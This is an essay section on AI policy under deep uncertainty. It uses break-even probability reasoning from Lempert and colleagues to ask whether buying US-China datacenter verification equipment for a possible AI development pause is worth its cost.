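### How likely would a slowdown have to be?

Some decisions don't need precise odds. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) recommend starting from the available policies and looking for the futures in which each would fail. An analyst can then work out how likely those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Lempert and his colleagues designed this approach for deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the odds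 of its inputs or how to value the results. AI politics seems to meet all three conditions.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to buy equipment that would let the United States and China check each other's datacenters. The equipment costs $2 billion, would be worth $40 billion if the two countries agreed to a pause within three years, and would otherwise be worth nothing. It is worth buying if the chance of an agreement in that time is above 5%. Every three-year figure in the table above is higher than 5%, so people who disagreed about whether the yearly rate was 5% or 20% could still agree to buy the equipment.

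IFP, a think tank whose proposals Clark describes in the same newsletter, lists faster development of this kind of technology as a "low-regret" policy. The label fits if the cost is low. If the equipment cost $12 billion instead, the break-even chance would be 30%, and the choice would depend on whether the yearly rate was nearer 10% or 20%.

This approach also involves subjective choices, as Lempert and colleagues admit, because analysts decide which futures and policies to test. An analyst who never considered a secret Chinese project, for example, could make the equipment look much safer than it was. But publishing the results does little to undermine them, because a break-even chance isn't a prediction that officials can fulfil or defy. Buying the equipment might also make an agreement more likely, in which case it could be worth $12 billion even if the chance of a pause without the purchase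 was below 30%.
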